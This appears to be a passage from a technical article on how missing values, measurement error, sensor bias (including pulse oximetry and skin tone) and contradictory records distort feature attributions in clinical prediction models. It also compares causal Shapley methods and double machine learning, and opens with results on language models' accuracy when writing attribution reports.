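When the instructions didn't mention missing tests, 17.5% of a sample of the small models' reports cited as evidence a test that nobody had done. Under each of the other instructions, at most 0.6% did. However, naming the missing tests sometimes led these models to report a gap that didn't exist. When the participant had had every test, 3.0% of the small models' reports still described one as unavailable. This never happened with the template, which let a model write "none".

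The last column matters most for a doctor who is deciding whether to order a scan. A statement counted as correct if it matched what happened when Kamalov restored the missing result, and a prediction counted as changed if it moved by at least 10 percentage points. The small models usually wrote that a missing test would change the prediction, but this was true in only 26% of cases. Writing "no change" every time would have been correct in about 74% of cases, more often than the small models were, even with checking.

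Kamalov concludes that Sonnet had the opposite bias and relied too much on the available evidence. Across all the instructions, Sonnet did mostly write that a missing test would not matter, but this was usually correct, since restoring the test made a difference in only 17% of cases. That bias is hard to reconcile with Sonnet's score of 6% in free prose, because saying that a missing test would not matter would nearly always have been correct. Sonnet probably also exaggerated the value of missing tests in free prose. None of the models had the information to answer the question, since an attribution table does not show how a new result would change the prediction.

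Phantom credit, meaning a contribution assigned to a filled-in value, can make this worse. Some reports contained advice that an amyloid scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, although that contribution came from a filled-in value rather than a scan result. Such statements appeared in 7.8% of the small models' sampled reports and 5.4% of Sonnet's, even with checking.

According to the paper's abstract, each unit of phantom attribution doubled the odds that a report cited a missing test as evidence. A unit is a rise in the phantom share from 0% to 100%, so moving from the best method's 12% to the worst method's 23% would raise the odds by only about 8%. Each additional missing test multiplied the odds by 2.37, so the number of missing tests mattered far more than the method used to fill in their values.

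These figures measure how well the reports matched the network, and the network could be wrong about the patient. Language models also did much of the checking, and one doctor reviewed 50 of the reports. In a smaller experiment on 60 people who were actually missing some of the tests, the small models behaved much as they did when results were hidden.

### What can a missingness indicator mean?

The indicator had the lowest phantom share in the dementia study and, by a small margin, the highest AUC. Kamalov also cites Sperrin and colleagues, who argue that a prediction model should be trained on data with the same kind of gaps as the data it will be used on, and that indicators can help in some settings. An indicator can also make a display less misleading. The label "Lactate not measured: −1" correctly describes what the model used, while a bar labelled "lactate" suggests that a result exists.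 This works only if the indicator has its own bar. The dementia study grouped each indicator with its test, so a reader would see one number for both.

The indicator is much weaker as evidence about causes. In the lactate example, a normal result raised the predicted risk from 14% to 19%. The increase can be correct as a prediction because doctors order the test for patients who worry them, but ordering the test did not make the patient sicker.

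The indicator's weight also depends on local testing habits. If the hospital began testing everyone, the model would add 5 points, before taking the result into account, to the predicted risk of each patient who would previously have gone untested, even though their health hadn't changed. A similar problem could arise if doctors ordered the test because of a high risk score, since the order would raise the score further.

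Testing may still help patients, because a result can lead to earlier treatment. As with a recorded treatment, the indicator's weight combines that benefit with the higher risk of the patients doctors choose to test, so even its sign does not show whether testing helps. A trial that assigned tests at random could show this.

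## What do wrong or contradictory records do to an explanation?

Even when staff record a value, it can be wrong. Six kinds of error affect explanations in different ways:

| Kind of error | Example | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Two blood pressure readings a minute apart differ by 8 points | Some of the credit for blood pressure moves to related inputs |
| Sensor bias | A fingertip sensor reads too high in some patients | Low oxygen gets too little credit in those patients |
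| Entry or unit mistake | A nurse types 98.6 °F into a Celsius field | A normal temperature gets credit as a fever |
| Wrong time | Staff enter a 9:00 reading as 10:00, after a drug given at 9:30 | The drug seems to come before the problem it treated |
| Wrong outcome label | A patient moves away and another hospital diagnoses diabetes | Features common among people who move look protective |
| Contradiction | A patient has insulin on the drug list but no diabetes on the diagnosis list | The credit depends on which list the model uses |

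Routine cleaning doesn't always help. Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, limited each measurement to the range between its 1st and 99th percentiles, to remove extreme values caused by entry errors. But if the 99th percentile for temperature is 39.5 °C, a normal Fahrenheit reading of 98.6 entered in the Celsius field becomes 39.5, and a healthy patient's record shows a high fever. Timing errors are harder to repair. Health records usually don't preserve the order of events within a visit, so Grout and colleagues put codes with the same date in random order. A model can't learn from such data whether a drug came before or after a symptom on the same day.

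### How random noise moves credit

Suppose low blood pressure harms patients and also makes their hands cold, but cold hands do no harm. Let X be how far a patient's true average blood pressure is below normal, and Z how cold their hands are. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The outcome is Y = X plus unrelated variation, so the true effects are 1 for low blood pressure and 0 for cold hands.

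Instead of X, the model receives a single cuff reading, W, which equals X plus random error with a variance of 0.25. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between patients, here 1/1.25 = 0.8. If W is the only input, its weight is the true effect times the reliability, as *Reflection on modern methods* explains. An effect of 1 therefore shrinks to 0.8.

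If the model also receives Z, some of the credit moves. The regression weights have to satisfy two equations, with the covariances among the inputs on the left and their covariances with the outcome on the right:

$$1.25\,b_W+0.8\,b_Z=1,\qquad 0.8\,b_W+b_Z=0.8.$$

The solution is

$$b_W=\frac{0.36}{0.61}\approx0.59,\qquad b_Z=\frac{0.20}{0.61}\approx0.33.$$

For a patient who is two units above average on both inputs, the display would show about +1.2 for blood pressure and +0.7 for cold hands. More than a third of the credit would go to cold hands, which have no effect on the outcome, so warming them would not help the patient.

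The model is not making a mistake, because if two patients have the same cuff reading, the one with colder hands probably has the lower true pressure. The true pressure is in effect a missing feature, and the reading and the cold hands are both proxies for it.

Adding patients would not correct the weights of 0.59 and 0.33, because they follow from the covariances in the whole population. If the unrelated variation in the outcome has a variance of 1, a study of 100 patients would estimate the weight for cold hands as 0.33 with a margin of error of 0.30. With 10,000 patients the margin would be 0.03, which would make the false conclusion that cold hands are harmful look more certain.

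Averaging four readings per patient reduces the error variance to 0.0625 and changes the weights to 0.85 and 0.12, closer to the true effects of 1 and 0. Statisticians can also correct the weights if they know the reliability, but *Regression dilution bias* points out that nobody can correct the random error in an individual patient's value. Because of that error, the causally accurate weights do not give the best predictions. If a developer applied the true effects to a single noisy reading, the estimate of the patient's true pressure would have an error variance of 0.25, compared with 0.15 for the misleading weights of 0.59 and 0.33.

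Noise in one cause can exaggerate the effect of a related input that was measured perfectly, according to *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*. So when there are several inputs, researchers can be wrong to assume, as they often do, that noise only weakens associations and that the true effect must be larger than the one they find.

Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, showed that noise in one input can distort the apparent effect of another. They used data on 7,395 people with vascular disease, of whom 1,309 later had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. They treated the original measurements as exact, added random noise and refitted their models 1,000 times. One model's main inputs were systolic blood pressure and the ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure at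 the ankle and the arm. Noise in the index made the effect of systolic pressure look larger. In another model, noise in diastolic pressure made that effect look smaller.

The signs of the associations explain the difference. People with high systolic pressure tended to have a low ankle-brachial index, which went with higher risk, so some of that risk was attributed to systolic pressure. They also tended to have high diastolic pressure, which went with lower risk in this model, so some of that apparent protection was attributed to systolic pressure too.

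### A sensor that reads too high

Averaging repeated readings does not remove an error that always goes in the same direction. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip sensors that measure SpO2, overestimate oxygen saturation more often in patients with darker skin.

Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within five minutes, using one pair from each of 87,971 American hospital stays. They counted a patient as having hidden hypoxemia if the blood sample showed an oxygen saturation below 88% but the oximeter showed 88% or more. The rate was 6.8% among 26,032 Black patients and 4.9% among 57,623 White patients. It was 6.0% among Hispanic patients and 4.8% among Asian patients, but those groups were much smaller.

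The size of the racial gap in hidden hypoxemia, which is low blood oxygen that the sensor misses, depends on how the condition is defined. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research that found it almost three times as common in Black patients as in White patients when sensor readings were between 92% and 96%. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* covers 9,023 pairs of measurements from 1,061 children. Low oxygen went undetected in 9.6% of the measurements from Black children and 5.8% of those from White children.

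These studies include only patients whose doctors ordered an arterial blood sample. In Wong's data, doctors ordered a sample during 5.6% of White patients' stays and 2.8% of Black patients' stays, so the rates may differ in patients who had no sample. Recorded race is also a crude measure of skin tone.

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem by measuring skin tone with a light meter. They collected 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units, using five sensor models the health service had supplied for home use. At the same arterial saturation, the sensors read between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points higher on average in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

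Such a small difference matters because patients and doctors act on thresholds. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the sensors read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements from patients with dark skin, depending on the sensor model. For patients with light skin, the range was 1.2% to 26.9%. But false alarms were less common with darker skin, because all five sensors tended to read too low at high saturations. Hospital monitors may perform differently from these home devices.

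Wong and colleagues also found that patients with hidden hypoxemia died in hospital more often than patients without it (about 21% versus 15% among Black patients, and 26% versus 15% among White patients). This compares patients who had very low oxygen with patients who did not, so it does not show that the sensor error caused the deaths. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of such studies, found the evidence too weak for firm conclusions about unequal harm.

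Regulators have responded slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about skin pigmentation in 2021 and issued draft guidance on testing in January 2025, according to its *Pulse Oximeters*. MedTech Dive reports that the draft recommends at least 150 participants across three skin-tone groups, while the 2013 guidance recommended at least 10 people, two of them with dark skin. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it was a second-tier priority for the coming year.

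Martin and colleagues think the draft is too lenient because it would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points between skin tones, about as large as the worst difference in their study. They also criticise the international standard in force at the time, which required tests on only 10 people and did not mention skin tone. ISO (2026), which replaced it in April, has an advisory annex on the "pigmentation differential". In June, the manufacturer Medtronic announced FDA clearance of a new sensor system that it had tested across the full range of skin tones. Better sensors will improve future data but won't correct the readings in existing records, which developers still use to train models.

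### What the display shows when low oxygen is hidden

Suppose a model predicts risk in per cent from saturation S, with an average of 96, and breathing rate R, with an average of 18:

$$f(S,R)=8+2\,(96-S)+0.5\,(R-18).$$

A patient may breathe 26 times a minute and have a true oxygen saturation of 87% while the sensor reads 97%. Wong and colleagues found that about 5% of Black patients with a reading of 97% had hidden hypoxemia, and that White patients had the same level of risk at a reading of 94%.

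| | Saturation | Breathing rate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sensor's 97% | −2 | +4 | 10% |
| With the true 87% | +18 | +4 | 30% |

The display would show oxygen lowering the patient's risk, even though low oxygen is the main danger. It would list fast breathing first, and a doctor who trusted the oxygen bar might look for pain or anxiety as the cause of the fast breathing. Recomputing the attribution would give −2 again, since that is the correct value for an input of 97.

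Sensor bias can also make an explanation attribute risk to skin tone itself. If the sensor reads one point too high in patients with darker skin, and the true risk rises by 2 percentage points for each point of saturation lost, a model that receives skin tone, or recorded race as a proxy for it, will learn to add 2 percentage points for darker skin at the same reading. This correction for the sensor's error makes the prediction more accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for a biological difference between groups. If the developers removed the input to prevent that mistake, the model would underestimate the risk of patients with darker skin.

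The credit an explanation gives to skin tone can have the opposite sign if the sensor also helps define the outcome. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Scoring based on oxygen readings found about 20% fewer of the airflow-identified breathing events in Black participants than in white participants.

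Suppose both groups really have 20 events an hour, but the scoring counts 15 in white patients and 12 in Black patients. A model that learned to predict the score would predict 3 fewer events an hour for Black patients, and its explanation would show darker skin as protective. The same sensor error makes darker skin look dangerous when it affects an input instead of the outcome.

When a measurement error affects both a model's input and the outcome it predicts, a test of the model's accuracy may not reveal the error. The Queensland deterioration tool predicts a "red flag" alert, which a low oxygen saturation reading (SpO2) can trigger. A patient with a true saturation of 87% but a reading of 97% would trigger no alert for oxygen. If the model predicted a low risk for this patient, researchers would count the prediction as correct.

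### Missing diagnosis codes and wrong outcomes

Errors in diagnosis codes can make a treatment look like the cause of the disease it treats. Grout and colleagues found a likely example in records from about 50 million Americans. They trained neural networks to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic lung disease or a heart attack within three years. (For heart attacks, they also included people who had already had one.)

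The data for the high blood pressure model was supposed to exclude anyone who took a blood pressure drug but had no diagnosis on record, since they probably already had the condition. But some blood pressure drugs had high values in the first SHAP results. The filter had missed some of these patients because of alternative spellings, coding errors and missing links between drugs and their categories.

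In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients with no recorded diagnosis of high blood pressure take a drug for it, and 60 of those 100 receive the missing code within three years. Only 150 of the other 9,900 receive a first diagnosis. The risk is 60% for patients on the drug and 2.1% on average, so an accurate attribution gives the drug about +58 percentage points. Yet the drug lowers blood pressure, and the "new" diagnosis only records a condition that the patient already had.

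After consulting clinicians, Grout and colleagues removed these patients and retrained the model. Its AUC on validation data fell from 0.924 to 0.922, because the removed patients had been easy to classify. The lower figure is a better measure of the model's value for prevention, since predicting a diagnosis for someone already on treatment doesn't help prevent it. The change of 0.002 is too small for anyone to have noticed the problem from accuracy alone. The paper says only that the high values "may indicate" missing codes. It doesn't report how many patients were affected or whether anyone checked their full records.

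Some wrong labels remained in the data. If patients changed insurer or moved away and were diagnosed elsewhere, the dataset counted them as never having had the disease. Grout and colleagues kept people with gaps in their records, partly because a gap could also mean good health, and partly because complete records are more common among wealthier people with private insurance.

This is a reasonable choice for fairness, but it can distort an explanation. Suppose that 10% of people develop diabetes whatever their insurance, but that 30% of those who develop it under one type of insurance leave the dataset before their diagnosis. The recorded risk for people with that insurance is then 7%, and the insurance looks protective. Grout and colleagues included insurance type as a feature, as a proxy for social conditions, so their models could have learned such a pattern.

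A few errors can have a large effect if they involve patients who died. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) used a New York hospital's records to try to reproduce a well-known study of pneumonia. The original study sorted patients into five classes, from the healthiest (class I) to the most severely ill (class V), and reported each class's death rate. An automatic search of the hospital's records found 18,715 cases. The results roughly followed the original study's, except that class I had almost twice the death rate of class II.

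When the researchers read the records, they found that many patients did not have pneumonia, and that many in class I belonged in class III or higher. Some patients had arrived severely ill and died in the emergency department before staff had time to record their symptoms. Apart from the death, their records looked like those of healthy people.

A few such patients can change a death rate. If 5 of 1,000 mildly ill patients die, the rate is 0.5%. Adding 10 patients who died before anyone recorded their symptoms raises it to 1.5%, although they make up only 1% of the group. A model fitted to these records would overestimate the risk of patients with no recorded symptoms, and its explanation could show the lack of symptoms as a danger.

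Hripcsak and colleagues then required a diagnosis code for pneumonia and, for patients admitted to hospital, a discharge summary. These stricter rules removed about 90% of the cases, leaving 1,935. Death rates were close to those in the original study, though the rate in class V was somewhat lower, perhaps because the rules had also filtered out the sickest patients. The researchers could judge the result only because they had a reliable study for comparison. They recommend reading a sample of records, especially those of the most and least ill patients and of patients who died.

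### When two records contradict each other

Hripcsak and colleagues describe traditional studies of patient records, in which an expert reads each file and decides which of two contradictory entries to believe. An automatic system needs a rule for making that choice, and different rules can produce different explanations.

Suppose a catheter in an artery shows a systolic pressure of 85 while a cuff on the arm shows 110 in the same minute. Two models use the same formula, with 8% as the average risk, 0.2 percentage points for each unit of pressure below 120, and 0.5 for each breath above 18. One takes its pressure from the catheter and the other from the cuff. For a patient who breathes 26 times a minute, they give these results:

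| Source of the pressure | Blood pressure | Breathing rate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter (85) | +7 | +4 | 19% |
| Cuff (110) | +2 | +4 | 14% |

The first explanation lists blood pressure first and the second lists breathing first. Each is correct about the reading its model used. A study that compared the two lists would record a disagreement, but a better attribution method or a vote among methods could not settle it. Someone has to check whether the catheter is blocked or the cuff is the wrong size. Averaging the readings would give a pressure of 97.5, which neither device measured, and a credit of +4.5.

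Contradictory fields can also make two explanations of the same model differ. Suppose a model predicts a 15% risk for patients with a diabetes code and 5% for those without, and ignores the drug list. A tenth of patients have the code, so the average predicted risk is 6%. Of the patients who take insulin, 95% have the code. A patient who takes insulin but has no code gets a predicted risk of 5%.

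Marginal Shapley values, which ignore the link between the two fields, give −1 to the missing code and 0 to insulin. Conditional values take the link into account. With only the insulin known, the average prediction is 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 5 = 14.5%, so

$$\phi_{\text{insulin}}=\tfrac12(14.5-6)+\tfrac12(5-5)=+4.25,\qquad \phi_{\text{code}}=\tfrac12(5-6)+\tfrac12(5-14.5)=-5.25.$$

Both explanations add up to −1. The marginal version correctly shows that the model uses only the diagnosis list, and the conditional version correctly shows that the drug list points to a higher risk. The conditional version is more useful for this patient because it shows large bars with opposite signs for two fields that normally agree, which suggests that one of the entries may be wrong. The marginal version would show a small, reassuring bar and hide the contradiction.

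### Experiments that add errors on purpose

Few studies have added realistic errors to clinical records and measured how the explanations change. *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* (Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It used records from 6,794 Americans aged 55 or over, half of whom had been diagnosed with dementia. The inputs were groups of related diagnosis codes, each marked as present or absent. The researchers treated the original data as correct, changed between 5% and 30% of the entries, and fitted three kinds of model to each version.

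Accuracy fell for every model as the errors increased. In the logistic regression with randomly chosen errors, the ten largest weights all shrank at the 5% error level, and their order changed. The largest fell from 0.98 to 0.37. The weight that had ranked fifth fell only from 0.75 to 0.64 and became the largest. The weight for tuberculosis, which had ranked fourth, fell from 0.83 to 0.05.

Switching 5% of all entries at random can make most "present" entries for a rare disease false. If 1% of patients have a code, about 0.95% of patients keep a correct "present" and 4.95% get a false one, so only 16% of the "present" entries are correct. For a code that 40% of patients have, 93% are correct. Real records may contain far fewer false diagnoses of rare diseases, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much ordinary errors would reorder the weights. It also measured the weights of whole models,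 not SHAP values for individual patients.

Other experiments change a patient's values after training and calculate the explanation again. Qureshi and colleagues added a little random noise to health data and found that SHAP explanations of a random forest generally changed less than LIME explanations. In one case, LIME's explanation changed considerably even though the predicted class stayed the same. They caution that this noise does not represent realistic changes in a patient. *DynSHAP* (2026) ran a similar test on models that predict survival over time. The explanations were less stable on a sparse clinical dataset, possibly because the model had overfitted and its predictions changed sharply with small changes in the inputs.

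These tests measure how sensitive an explanation is to a small error in one patient's record. They do not show what happens when the same kind of error recurs throughout the training data, as with a biased sensor or a missing diagnosis code. Such errors change the model itself, and an explanation can then be stable and still credit the wrong input.

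## Can causal knowledge correct an attribution?

Hospital records alone could not distinguish the two invented wards, one where low blood pressure was harmful and one where an unrecorded infection did the harm. Someone who knows how infection, blood pressure and deterioration affect one another could supply that knowledge as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Researchers have developed several methods that use causal knowledge, and these methods have two different aims:

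- **Explaining the model:** how would the prediction change if someone set a feature to a given value, and the other features responded as they do in real patients?
- **Estimating an effect on the patient:** how would the outcome change?

If f(X) is the prediction and Y the outcome, the first aim concerns E[f(X) | do(Xᵢ = x)] and the second concerns E[Y | do(Xᵢ = x)].

A method can correctly explain what causes a model's output and still be wrong about what affects the patient. On ward B, where blood pressure is the model's only input, the +13.5 points for low pressure is a correct causal explanation of the model, even though low blood pressure has no effect on the patient.

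A causal explanation of a model matches the features' effects on the patient if the graph is right and conditions like those Cheng and colleagues set for simpler attributions hold. The most important condition is that the features include every confounder. If the staff on ward B recorded infection, a perfect model would predict 50% for infected patients and 5% for the rest, whatever their blood pressure. A causal explanation of that model would attribute nothing to blood pressure, which matches its lack of effect on the patient.

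Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, pursue the first aim with a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 240 images, half of them from pneumonia patients, and seven findings from the radiologists' reports. Across 100 resamples of the data, the findings that appeared most often as possible causes of the network's output were collapsed lung tissue, hazy patches and fluid around the lungs. They assume a causal graph in which the disease causes the findings, so draining the fluid might change the network's output but would not cure the pneumonia.

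### Moving credit to the root cause

In an invented example, a model has two features, blood loss and blood pressure. Each litre of blood lost lowers the pressure by 20 units on average. The model gives no weight to blood loss and adds 0.5 percentage points of risk for each unit of pressure below average. A patient has lost one litre more than average and has a pressure 30 units below average, so the predicted risk is 15 percentage points above average.

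If we know only the blood loss, we expect a pressure 20 units below average, and so a prediction 10 points above average. Once we know the pressure, the prediction is 15 points above average whether or not we know the blood loss. Adding blood loss first gives it 10 points and leaves 5 for pressure. Adding pressure first gives pressure all 15. Conditional Shapley values average the two orders, which gives 5 points to blood loss and 10 to pressure. Marginal Shapley values give 0 to blood loss and 15 to pressure, because the model does not use blood loss.

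Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose using only the orders in which known causes come before their effects:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i)-v(\text{features before } i)\bigr].$$

Here π is an order and w(π) is its weight, which is zero for any order that puts an effect before its cause. Blood loss therefore gets 10 points and pressure gets 5. This weighting violates the rule that two features with identical information about the prediction must get equal credit.

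*Causal Shapley Values*, by Heskes and colleagues, keeps all the orders but defines v(S) as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], the average prediction if someone set the features in S to this patient's values. For blood loss and pressure this gives 5 and 10, the same as the conditional values. The results differ when two features have a common cause. Suppose the first feature is fever instead of blood loss, and an infection causes both the fever and the low pressure. If one degree of fever goes with a pressure 20 units lower, the data look the same as in the blood-loss example, but giving someone a fever would not change their pressure.

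| Method | Blood loss and pressure (first causes second) | Fever and pressure (common cause) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 15 | 0 and 15 |
| Conditional | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 |
| Asymmetric | 10 and 5 | 5 and 10 |
| Causal | 5 and 10 | 0 and 15 |

Only the causal values credit blood loss for lowering the pressure while giving nothing to fever.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model of bicycle hire in Washington. It predicted about 6,100 hires for an October day and 6,200 for a December day, both at about 13 °C. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Causal values also credited the season, because 13 °C is cold for October and warm for December. A doctor might similarly want to know whether a patient's blood pressure is low given how much blood they have lost.

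These methods do not need a complete graph. To explain a model that predicts income from census data, Frye and colleagues specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because sex affects marital status, occupation and working hours. The software described in *shapr* (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal values. Users arrange the features in ordered groups and, for causal values, state whether each group is subject to confounding.

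Even a correct graph does not determine how to divide the attribution among the features. Frye and colleagues also describe the opposite weighting, which puts effects before causes and would give blood loss 0 and pressure 15. The choice depends on whether the reader wants the root cause or the immediate one. Neither weighting shows whether a transfusion or a drug would help more.

Asymmetric values can also change when a user draws a causal arrow from one input to another that it doesn't affect. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs is "yes", and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of ¼. If the user draws an arrow that places the first input before the second, the credits become 0 and ½.

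A missing variable can make a causal attribution wrong even as an explanation of the model. Sani and colleagues construct a case in which the model's output includes the product of two related features. If the user leaves the second feature out of the causal graph, the first feature's credit is zero whenever its value is average. The correct credit is minus half the covariance of the two features, times the weight on their product, or −2 if the covariance is 4 and the weight is 1.

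### Setting the context instead of observing it

Causal Shapley values do not work well when the outcome causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms and abnormal test results. Martin and Haufe found that these values still show carbohydrate lowering the risk of diabetes in the breakfast example. For the patient who ate 110 grams, the causal Shapley value is about −39 points, almost the same as the conditional value of −38. This is a correct explanation of the model, which lowers its prediction when carbohydrate rises and glucose stays the same.

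Their alternative, the causal context or cc-Shapley value, uses the outcome Y instead of the model's prediction. It observes the feature that is to receive credit, but sets the features that form its context:

$$\phi^{cc}_i=\sum_{S}\gamma(S)\,\bigl(E[Y\mid X_i,do(S)]-E[Y\mid do(S)]\bigr),$$

where γ(S) is the usual Shapley weight. They prove that a feature gets zero if the graph has no open path between it and the outcome. An open path is one along which an association can pass. A collider blocks a path, but observing the collider can open it. Observing glucose therefore links breakfast to diabetes. Setting glucose removes the arrows that point to it, so the path stays closed and carbohydrate gets a credit of zero.

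Glucose still gets +38 for this patient. The average risk is 15%, so the bars now add up to 53%, although the correct prediction is 15%. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values do not generally add up to the prediction, so a hospital could not simply use them to replace the bars on an existing display.

The method also corrected the sign for body mass index in the simulation with fasting patients. In a test on real data, Martin and Haufe used measurements of eight signalling proteins and a published causal graph, and predicted the level of the protein PKA. On its own, another protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA. Ordinary Shapley values showed a mixed or even negative relationship, while cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive one. For a third protein, Jnk, both methods agreed with the simple association.

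This result is encouraging but depends heavily on the graph. Martin and Haufe fitted equations to the real measurements, following the graph's arrows, then calculated both kinds of value on data simulated from those equations. An error in the graph would have affected the simulated data too, so the test could not have revealed it.

A cc-Shapley value also does not measure the effect of a treatment. Glucose gets +38 although it does not cause diabetes in this example. On ward B, low blood pressure still gets +13.5 because there are no other features to set. Even if staff recorded the infection, low blood pressure would get +6.75, the average of 13.5 with no context and zero with infection set. Martin and Haufe contrast their method with do-Shapley values, which set the credited feature as well. Carbohydrate and glucose both get a do-Shapley value of zero, which is correct for effects but useless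 to someone who wants to know which test result points to diabetes.

### Can software learn the graph from hospital data?

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to avoid the need for an expert to draw the graph. Their method has four steps:

1. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, either on their own or after accounting for others, and then works out the direction of some of the remaining links.
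2. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow. The program multiplies these strengths along each path to the outcome and adds up the paths.
3. The program calculates Shapley values. It draws each left-out feature from a bell curve around a linear prediction from its direct causes.
4. It multiplies each value by the feature's share of the total causal strength, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction.

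In a simulation, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also made people drink more coffee. Kernel SHAP gave coffee a credit of 1.95, while Causal SHAP correctly gave it zero. Causal SHAP is designed to give zero credit to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, so the test mainly shows that the PC algorithm can find a simple graph when the data include all the causes.

The tests on real patient data are much less informative. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured its accuracy at each step. On the irritable bowel syndrome data, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the next best method 0.8589. On the colorectal cancer data, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. Scores typically varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. A ranking can also do well on this test because it puts good predictors first,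 whether or not they are causes.

Hospital data violate the method's main assumptions. Ng and colleagues assume that no hidden variables influence the data, but hospitals often don't record frailty, severity or the reasons for treatment. On ward B, the algorithm would find that blood pressure and deterioration are related and keep the link. The rescaling would then give blood pressure the full +13.5. The method also assumes a graph without loops, but oxygen changes saturation, and nurses adjust oxygen in response to saturation. Its linear equations also fit saturation poorly, because saturation levels off.

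Like other algorithms of this kind, PC also treats independence as evidence that there is no direct causal link. Good care can make that inference wrong. In the invented oxygen example, staff responded fully to lung disease, which kept saturation unrelated to the severity of the disease and therefore to the risk of death. PC would remove the link between saturation and death, although both depend on the lungs. Both would still be related to oxygen flow, so PC's rule for assigning directions would make saturation and death causes of the flow unless someone ruled that out.

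Ng and colleagues plan to try an algorithm called FCI, which allows for hidden variables. Sani and colleagues already use it and tested it on simulated pictures of shapes. When they left out one shape that influenced the model's output, FCI correctly showed that another shape was related to the output only through a hidden common cause. This is an improvement, but FCI makes the same inference from independence, so it could also give a wrong answer in the oxygen example.

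### Estimating the effect of a treatment directly

A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment works does not need to divide a prediction among all the features. Double machine learning estimates the effect of one variable at a time. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, start from the equation

$$Y=\theta D+g(X)+\varepsilon,$$

where D is the treatment, θ is its effect, X is the set of recorded confounders, and g is a function of any shape. The method predicts D from X and, separately, predicts Y from X. It then subtracts these predictions from the actual values and fits a line to what is left. The slope of that line is the estimate of θ.

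The earlier example of a treatment for severe illness shows how this works. The treatment went to 90% of severely ill patients and 10% of the others, and lowered their risk of death by 10 and 5 points respectively, an average effect of −7.5 points. But 36.5% of treated patients died, compared with 14% of untreated patients, so a simple comparison gives +22.5 points. Severity is the only confounder, and subtracting the predictions leaves these differences:

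| Group | Share of patients | Treatment minus prediction | Risk minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 45% | +0.1 | −1 |
| Severe, untreated | 5% | −0.9 | +9 |
| Mild, treated | 5% | +0.9 | −4.5 |
| Mild, untreated | 45% | −0.1 | +0.5 |

Multiplying the two differences in each row and averaging the products over all patients gives −0.675. Dividing this by the average squared treatment difference, 0.09, gives a slope of −7.5, which is the true average effect. For a severely ill patient who got the treatment, the conditional Shapley value was +5.1 and the marginal value was −3.9.

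When there are many confounders, machine learning can make the two predictions, but its errors can bias the slope. Ahrens and colleagues describe two safeguards. The method estimates the slope with an equation in which small prediction errors have little influence, and it makes each patient's predictions with models fitted to other patients. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) shows how to apply the approach to average treatment effects in observational data. The results can still depend on the choice of algorithm. When Ahrens and colleagues revisited a study of pay in an online labour market, reasonable choices led to substantially different estimates.

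### When it repairs a SHAP plot and when it fails

Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, tested the method with Dillon, LaRiviere and other colleagues at Microsoft, including economists. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, they simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew each feature's true effect on whether a customer renewed.

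Advertising had no effect on renewals, but the SHAP plot showed that customers were more likely to renew if the company spent more on advertising to them. The company advertised more to frequent users and to customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups renewed more often anyway. The data included usage and upgrades, so double machine learning could adjust for them. It found no evidence of an effect from advertising (p = 0.85).

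Double machine learning failed for discounts. Discounts slightly increased renewals, but SHAP showed the opposite because sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed to have little need for the product. Nobody had recorded that need, so double machine learning still estimated a large negative effect after adjusting for all seven other recorded features. Confounding by indication creates the same problem when nobody records how ill the patients looked. In the treatment example, leaving out severity would return the estimate to +22.5.

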